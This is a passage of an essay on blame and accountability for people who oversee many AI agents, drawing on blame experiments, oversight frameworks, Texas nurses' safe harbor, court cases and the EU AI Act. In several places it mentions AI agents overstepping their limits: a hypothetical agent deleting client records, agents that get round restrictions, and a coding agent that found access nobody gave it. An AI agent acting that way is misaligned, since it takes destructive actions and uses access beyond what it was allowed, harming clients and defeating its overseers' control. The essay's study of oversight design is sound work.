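People seem to fault the human more when the task was hers, and the organisation more when she was only using its product. It probably also matters whether people know that the organisation did something wrong, as participants did in Carro and Lagnado's story. These studies differ in many other ways, and the result for the autonomous car concerns liability for damages, so this pattern is only a plausible reading. It suggests that the employee is poorly placed to avoid blame, because stepping in was her job and the firm's main fault, the workload, is hard for outsiders to see.

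Other evidence, including the result about soldiers and autonomous robots from McManus and colleagues, suggests that blame can move past the nearest human. Nguyen and colleagues cite research by Valerie Hans in which jurors held corporations to a higher standard of conduct than individuals, apparently not just because corporations can afford to pay. Still, researchers have good reason to expect blame to stay with the nearest human when she has an obvious duty and the organisation's part is not visible.

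Killoran and Park point out that people can also blame the AI and look no further. If the public decides that "the algorithm" denied a patient care, nobody may ask which executives chose to use it. For an employer that set an impossible workload, it makes little difference whether people blame the overseer or the AI, because either way they may never ask about the workload.

### Telling people about the workload

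Nobody in Nguyen and colleagues' four cases or in the bank-hacking story is short of time or staff. The closest evidence on how workload information would affect blame comes from Avery's lesson about handoffs, which covered something of what a human can manage, and the story about the careless developer, which described an organisation's fault. People blamed the human less in both. Information about workload can show both that the employee was less able to act and that the firm made a bad decision.

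An experiment could separate the two by changing the reason for the overload. In each version below, an agent deletes the client's records in nine seconds while the employee is reading another agent's output.

| What participants read | How able she seems | How much the firm seems at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the other agents | Quite able | Not much |
| A colleague fell ill that morning, so she is watching his eight agents as well as her four | Barely able | Not much |
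| The firm cut the colleague's job to save money and refused her request for a replacement | Barely able | Clearly at fault |

If people excuse the overseer because she could do so little, blame for her should fall by about the same amount in the second and third versions. If they excuse her mainly because they can blame someone else, it should fall much more in the third than in the second. Participants would have to rate her and the firm separately, because if they divided the blame between the two, her share would shrink in the third version even if they blamed her no less.

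The firm's rating is just as informative. It could stay low in the third version if people see staffing as an ordinary business decision and the deletion as the employee's failure. If they excused her, her share of the blame would then disappear instead of moving to the people who had set the workload.

Researchers could give the same three versions to people judging a nurse with too many patients, a social worker with too many cases or a content moderator with an hourly quota. The results might differ, because most people can picture a crowded ward more easily than a screen full of agents. They may make some allowance for a nurse's workload before they learn how many patients she has.

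Outside an experiment, someone has to supply this information. The firm holds the logs, but it may prefer to talk about the employee's training and her stop button. Killoran and Park suggest that institutions should treat complaints such as "I couldn't change what it decided" as evidence that people have lost authority to a system. On the same principle, a manager could investigate the workload when the employee says she couldn't keep up, but he may have set that workload himself.

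## Designing oversight roles so that accountability matches capacity

A firm can test an overseer's job before a deletion happens to learn whether she could stop one. If the job turns out to be impossible, the firm can change the workload or the controls, or at least decide in advance which failures it won't blame her for.

### Conditions a firm can check

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue that an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions. She must have causal power, meaning she can make a real difference to the system or its effects, and epistemic access, meaning she knows enough about the risk and how to reduce it. She must also have self-control, which includes being able to keep her attention on the task, and fitting intentions, meaning she wants to do the job properly.

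Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three conditions also make someone morally responsible for an outcome. A firm that deprives its overseer of information therefore makes her both worse at the job and less responsible for what she misses. This is a philosophical proposal, and the people who judged Robyn, the distracted driver, did not clearly reason this way. Sterz and colleagues also treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and leave open how much a given job requires.

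In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) turn these conditions into more practical questions. To monitor a system, an overseer must get the right information in time, notice it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, she needs the authority, skill and willingness to act, and an intervention that is available and workable in that situation. The table lists five checks based on their questions. The methods of checking are suggestions.

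| What she needs | How the firm could check | The employee with a dozen agents |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Reconstruct her screen just before past failures and look for a sign of trouble | Fails, because she was reading another agent's output |
| Time | Compare how long the harm takes with how long a trained person needs to notice, understand and stop it | Fails, because the deletion took nine seconds |
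| Skill | Plant harmless test failures in her routine work and count how many she catches | Trained, but untested |
| Authority | Ask what she may halt without permission, and what happened to the last person who halted something | Passes on paper |
| A working intervention | Run a drill in which she stops an agent partway through a task | Fails for anything this fast |

Since she needs all five, her training and her permission to press stop don't make up for the conditions she fails.

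Drills can make an overseer seem more able to prevent harm than they normally are, because people who expect a test pay more attention. A firm should run some drills without warning, late in a shift.

Gaube and colleagues also provide a template for documenting who oversees what, which they applied to hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, writing down the roles showed that each of two overseers might leave a problem to the other, so adding a second overseer doesn't automatically double the capacity to prevent harm. These exercises tested whether people could use the template, not whether overseers caught more errors afterwards.

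### Fewer agents, or fewer decisions

The simplest remedy for an impossible load is to cap the number of agents each person oversees. This costs money, because a firm that lowers the number from twelve to four has to employ three overseers instead of one or switch off eight agents. The cap is also crude, since four agents that make payments may need more attention than twenty that draft hotel descriptions. A better rule would cap the minutes of review work that the agents create per hour, and leave some slack for when several things go wrong at once.

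An overseer's workload can also be too light. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a job overseeing autonomous vehicles so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on workshops about the design of such jobs, stresses that the work should be stimulating. A firm that gives someone a single reliable agent to watch all day may cause the same inattention.

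There is indirect evidence that capping the number of agents per overseer would improve detection. Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands after they had dealt with many requests, but the company did not assign people different numbers of agents. The effect on blame is harder to predict. A cap might well increase blame for the failures that remain, because an overseer with four agents has less of an excuse. That would be fair if she could have caught them.

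Reviewing only consequential actions makes better use of an overseer's time, but some harmful actions will look trivial and go unread. Sterz and colleagues describe one way of choosing what a person sees, called conformal prediction. The machine produces a set of answers that contains the correct one with a probability fixed in advance, such as 95%. If the set has only one answer, the machine goes ahead. If it has several, a person chooses among them. For certain tasks, people who chose from these sets made more accurate decisions. Researchers could check the machine on those tasks because each had a correct answer. A decision such as whether an agent should delete certain files may have no correct answer to check against until the client complains.

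Observers may still blame the employee for a harmful action that she skipped reviewing. The firm can reduce this risk by writing down the rule for which actions to skip and naming the person who approved it, so that observers can see who was responsible for the decision not to review the action.

### Limits set before an agent starts

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, argue that the two usual kinds of review work badly for AI agents. Reviewing every action loses the benefit of delegating, while looking only at overall patterns often catches harm too late. Their example is the head of a research group whose AI secretary handles dozens of messages and meetings an hour. She sets rules beforehand, including when the agent has to stop and ask her, rather than approving each reply. Afterwards she reads the logs and revises the rules.

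The idea comes partly from Thomas Sheridan's work on supervisory control, which divides a supervisor's job into planning, teaching the machine, monitoring, intervening and learning from the result. Monitoring is the hardest to do well for long. Baum and colleagues therefore shift the supervisor's effort towards planning and teaching before the work starts and learning after it ends. They reserve intervention for the cases the rules specify.

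The employee's firm could deny its agents permission to delete client records, which would make the nine-second deletion impossible, or require approval for every such deletion, which would delay it until she had read the request. These limits would make the agents less useful, each approval request would add to her queue, and somebody would have to foresee the harm. The firm would also need to put the limit in the access controls, because agents may not follow an instruction. Crane said that his coding agent had found access he never gave it.

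Baum and colleagues name four points at which such limits can fail: specification, translation, compliance and inspection. In the employee's firm, perhaps nobody thought to forbid the deletion, an engineer set up the permission wrongly, the agent found a way round the restriction, or nobody read the logs that had shown a near miss the week before. Different people may be at fault in each case, and in most of them it makes little sense to ask why the employee didn't press stop. But if the firm makes her write all the rules herself without giving her time to do it, she will get the blame for bad rules instead of slow reactions.

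The drone experiment by Faas and colleagues is some evidence that limiting an overseer's options improves safety, because people left with a single action decided better and faster. However, the researchers built the system so that it never removed the correct action in the nine flights used to measure accuracy. Participants with one option did well by accepting it, and across all groups people rejected every action in fewer than 2% of decisions. The result is therefore weak evidence about what happens when the system removes the correct action. Faas and colleagues ask whether it still makes sense to require a human overseer where safety improves only once she has no choice left.

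### Repairing or removing a button

Sterz and colleagues warn against "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work or a workplace that ignores whatever the overseer does. The employee's override works, but too slowly, so the firm may be able to fix it.

One solution is to slow the harm down. Suppose the firm's software holds every deletion for 30 minutes and shows it on a list, which the employee checks every 20 minutes. Even if a deletion joins the list just after she has looked, she will see it with ten minutes left to cancel it. The button that was useless when a deletion took nine seconds now lets her prevent the loss. The drawback is that legitimate deletions are delayed too, including those that clients have urgently requested. A backup in a separate place would also help, by making the loss reversible.

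Some harms can't be slowed down or reversed, as when an agent sends confidential data to a stranger. In such cases, the firm could remove the overseer's stop button. This measure has the most direct evidence about blame, since people in the experiments by Arnestad and colleagues blamed the human less when the car or the surgical robot had no manual mode. But an employer could use that finding to justify removing controls that are still of some use, such as a button that can't prevent the first leak but may prevent a second. It would be safer to keep the button and describe it accurately in the training, the contract and any incident report, for example as a way to stop further actions.

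### Records of what the overseer saw

A firm can also record what was on the employee's screen, how many items were waiting, how long she had for each, and when the first sign of trouble appeared. These records address two causes of unfair blame: outsiders can't see her workload, and hindsight makes the one bad action stand out. They don't help her catch problems at the time, but the firm can learn from them. Mock jurors took an AI's error rate into account when they judged a radiologist, which gives some reason to think observers would consider workload too.

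Records of an overseer's work can also be used against the overseer, as when a lawyer used a radiologist's computer logs to call him lax. A log of an employee's speed is misleading without a log of her queue, so the firm should keep both. She should have access to them even if the firm would rather not publish them. Detailed monitoring also intrudes on her privacy.

Sterz and colleagues suggest that overseers who have to file a report whenever they override a system may stop overriding it when they can't easily explain their doubts. Automatic records avoid some of this problem. If a firm wants written reasons, it could ask for them after a sample of approvals as well as after overrides, so that agreeing with the machine isn't always the easier option.

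### A protected right to refuse a load

All of these measures depend on the employer. An overseer whose employer won't adopt them can only warn someone, and a warning may achieve little, as with Dana, who was told to take on eight more agents or quit. Nurses in Texas have a formal procedure for this situation, called safe harbor.

A nurse in Texas who believes that an assignment would breach her duty to a patient, for example because there are too few staff, can ask a committee to decide whether it would. The Texas Occupations Code's *Request for Peer Review Committee Determination* (2025) forbids her employer to discipline or dismiss her for asking in good faith, and no contract can take this right away. The state's nursing board can't discipline her for doing the work while the committee is deciding.

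A nurse in Texas has to request safe harbor before she starts an assignment, or when it changes so much that she thinks patients may come to harm, according to the Texas Board of Nursing's *General Information About Safe Harbor* (2020). At first, she only needs to write a short note giving the time and place, who made the assignment and why she objects. If patients need her immediately, she can object aloud and her supervisor has to write it down. She then completes a fuller account before she goes home.

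The Texas Board of Nursing's *Frequently Asked Questions* explain that nurses make up three-quarters of the committee, and that nobody with power over the nurse's employment may sit on it. The committee has 14 days to reach a decision, according to the Board's *BON Safe Harbor Resources for Facilities*. A senior nursing administrator who thinks the decision is wrong can reject it but must record the reasons.

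In the meantime, the board expects the nurse to work the shift if the problem is an ordinary shortage of staff. She can refuse if the work would be criminal or unprofessional, or if she lacks the basic skills for it. Safe harbor therefore protects her job and her licence, but it doesn't make that night's patients safer unless her objection persuades the supervisor to find more staff. It also doesn't affect civil or criminal liability, so a patient's family can still sue her.

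Texas has a second procedure, for use after an incident. When a committee reviews a nurse's mistake, it also considers whether factors beyond her control contributed, and reports any it finds to a patient safety committee. It does this even if her employer has already dismissed her over the mistake. Because the committee has to ask about her capacity, she doesn't need to raise it herself and risk sounding as if she is making excuses.

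A similar right could be stronger for people who oversee AI agents. A nurse has to keep working because her patients still need care, but most agents can stop. A firm could agree that when an overseer declares her load unsafe, the agents she can't check will pause until someone has reviewed the assignment. This wouldn't suit an agent that helps run a power station, where a sudden stop might be dangerous. It would also let an overseer halt profitable work for a bad reason. Texas guards against similar misuse by requiring nurses to have a reasonable basis for each request.

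It is hard to say how well safe harbor works. When New Mexico considered a similar law, its Safe Harbor for Nurses Task Force judged the Texas process burdensome and had no figures on retaliation. A right to refuse may also increase blame for people who don't use it. Ruth would deserve that blame, because she asked for twelve agents to earn a bonus. Someone who kept quiet because her manager punishes complaints in ways no rule can cover would not deserve it, but the two would look the same to an outsider.

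### How courts connect responsibility with power

Courts have judged overseers of large organisations for much longer than overseers of AI. *United States v. Park* (1975) concerned John Park, the president of Acme Markets, a food chain with 36,000 employees, 874 shops and 16 warehouses. Inspectors found rodents in its Baltimore warehouse, and prosecutors charged the company and Park under a law that does not require proof that the accused knew of any wrongdoing. Park said he had delegated sanitation to dependable subordinates. The jury convicted him, and he was fined $50 on each of five counts. An appeal court overturned the conviction, but the U.S. Supreme Court restored it, six to three.

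The majority held that the law requires the highest standard of foresight and vigilance, but not "that which is objectively impossible". An executive who claims he was powerless to prevent the violation must produce some evidence of this, and the government must then prove beyond reasonable doubt that he had the power. This is more favorable to the accused than many disciplinary hearings, where an employee may have to prove that she could not have prevented the harm.

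Park's lawyer had asked the jury what anyone could do about so many shops except hire good people. The court answered in a footnote that even if nobody could fully control daily conditions in 874 shops, that didn't mean Park couldn't have prevented or promptly corrected basic sanitary problems in 16 warehouses. He had also received an official letter about rodents in the Philadelphia warehouse the year before, so he knew that his system of delegation was failing. By this reasoning, an overseer whose whole job is too large to manage is still responsible for failures in the part she could manage. If the employee's software had put three urgent alerts in a separate list and she never opened it, she couldn't excuse herself by saying that she had nine other agents to oversee.

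The case also shows how the word "responsible" can cause confusion in court. Park agreed in his testimony that he was responsible for "any result which occurs in our company", which may have meant no more than that he was its president. Justice Potter Stewart complained in his dissent that the trial judge told jurors to convict Park if he had "a responsible relation to the situation" but did not explain what that meant.

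Military law has a similar test. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, a commander can be guilty of his troops' crimes if he could have prevented or punished them and did not take "all necessary and reasonable measures" to do so. Jean-Pierre Bemba led a Congolese armed movement whose soldiers murdered, raped and pillaged in the Central African Republic in 2002 and 2003. The court convicted him in 2016 and sentenced him to 18 years in prison, but its appeal judges acquitted him in 2018 by three votes to two, as the ICC Forum's *Invited Experts on Responsibility Question* recounts.

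According to the ICC's appeal judgment (2018), the trial judges thought Bemba could have trained and supervised his troops better, moved them away from civilians, held genuine investigations and dismissed offenders. Bemba replied that the judges had compiled this list with hindsight, and that the law required only what was materially possible for him at the time. For instance, he said his troops were part of a larger force, so he couldn't have moved them on his own without risking deaths from friendly fire. The majority agreed that the trial judges had not fully appreciated the limits he faced. The other two judges dissented and would have upheld the conviction.

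The test covers measures that a commander could have taken over several months, and doesn't require him to have been able to stop each crime. It is therefore a better model for judging the manager who decided how many agents the employee would watch than for judging the employee herself. But the judges applied the same words to the same record and still disagreed about what had been in Bemba's power, and an employer with fewer facts and less time is unlikely to do better.

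### The EU's rules, and guidance on agents

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that develop high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers should be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware that they may trust it too much, disregard or override its output, and stop it safely. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need.

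Together, the two articles cover most of the five conditions in the table. Neither specifies how many systems one person may oversee or how much time that person should have for each decision. A regulator could read both requirements into "effectively" and "support", since nobody can oversee a system effectively without time to look at it. But a firm could also claim that it had complied by pointing to a trained employee with a stop button. Gaube and colleagues warn that compliance is hard to test because the criteria are hard to put into practice.

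These duties are not yet in force. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. These systems include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, the National Law Review reports. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the duties start on 2 August 2028.

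Even then, many agents will fall outside the rules. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, explain that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk, and most of the Act's duties apply only to high-risk systems. An agent that maintains booking software probably isn't high-risk, so the employee's firm might owe her nothing under Article 26. Gardhouse and colleagues also consider the Act's approach to oversight poorly suited to systems meant to work largely without people.

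Singapore's voluntary framework for agentic AI, published in January 2026, advises organisations to limit an agent's autonomy and access in advance and to define when a person must approve its actions. Baum and colleagues recommend something similar. However, requiring approval doesn't protect anyone if the person has only twelve seconds for each request.

### Whether excuses weaken vigilance

A serious objection to excusing overloaded overseers is that if the employee knows "I had too many agents" will always clear her, she may pay less attention to the agents she can watch, or agree to take on more. Sterz and colleagues accept that people who expect to justify their conduct may try harder to stay informed and alert, though they may also become more stressed. Critics of the Bemba judgment had a similar worry. Amnesty International's *Remoteness in itself cannot serve as a defence to command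 responsibility* says that commentators were right to fear that general distinctions based on a commander's location would let distant commanders shirk their duties.

Blame can make people more careful only where more care would help. However much she feared blame, the employee could not have stopped a nine-second deletion by an agent she wasn't watching. In most overloaded jobs, though, an overseer who tries harder catches more failures, so her employer has good reason to hold her accountable for that part of the work.

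A single failure is not enough to tell a lazy overseer from an unlucky one, but many planted failures can be. Suppose that in tests, a careful person with this workload catches one planted failure in three. Out of 30, she should catch about ten. If each is an independent one-in-three chance, she would catch three or fewer by bad luck only about once in 300 times. An overseer who does that badly owes an explanation, while one who catches ten has done her job, even if one of the 20 she missed had been real and a client had lost its records as a result.

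The objection also says that nobody will answer for the loss if the overseer doesn't. The natural reply is that whoever set the overseer's workload should answer for the loss, because that person could have set a smaller workload. Baum and colleagues similarly argue that a person who deploys an agent is answerable for what it does, whether or not she was at fault, because she had an earlier opportunity to take precautions. Answerability here is weaker than blame. A manager who had good evidence that one person could watch twelve agents may not deserve criticism when that proves wrong, but he still owes the client an explanation and should change the number of agents each person watches.

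Several people may have helped set the load. The manager may have followed a budget that a director imposed, and the director may have believed a vendor who advertised that one person could supervise 50 agents. Each can claim, much as the employee does, that they couldn't have prevented the harm. A firm could avoid this by naming one person to approve the load before the work starts. The Supreme Court described the executives liable under the food law as people with responsibility and "power commensurate with that responsibility", and the person who approves the load should have matching power too. If that person can't hire anyone or switch off any agents, they too could be blamed for a harm they couldn't prevent.
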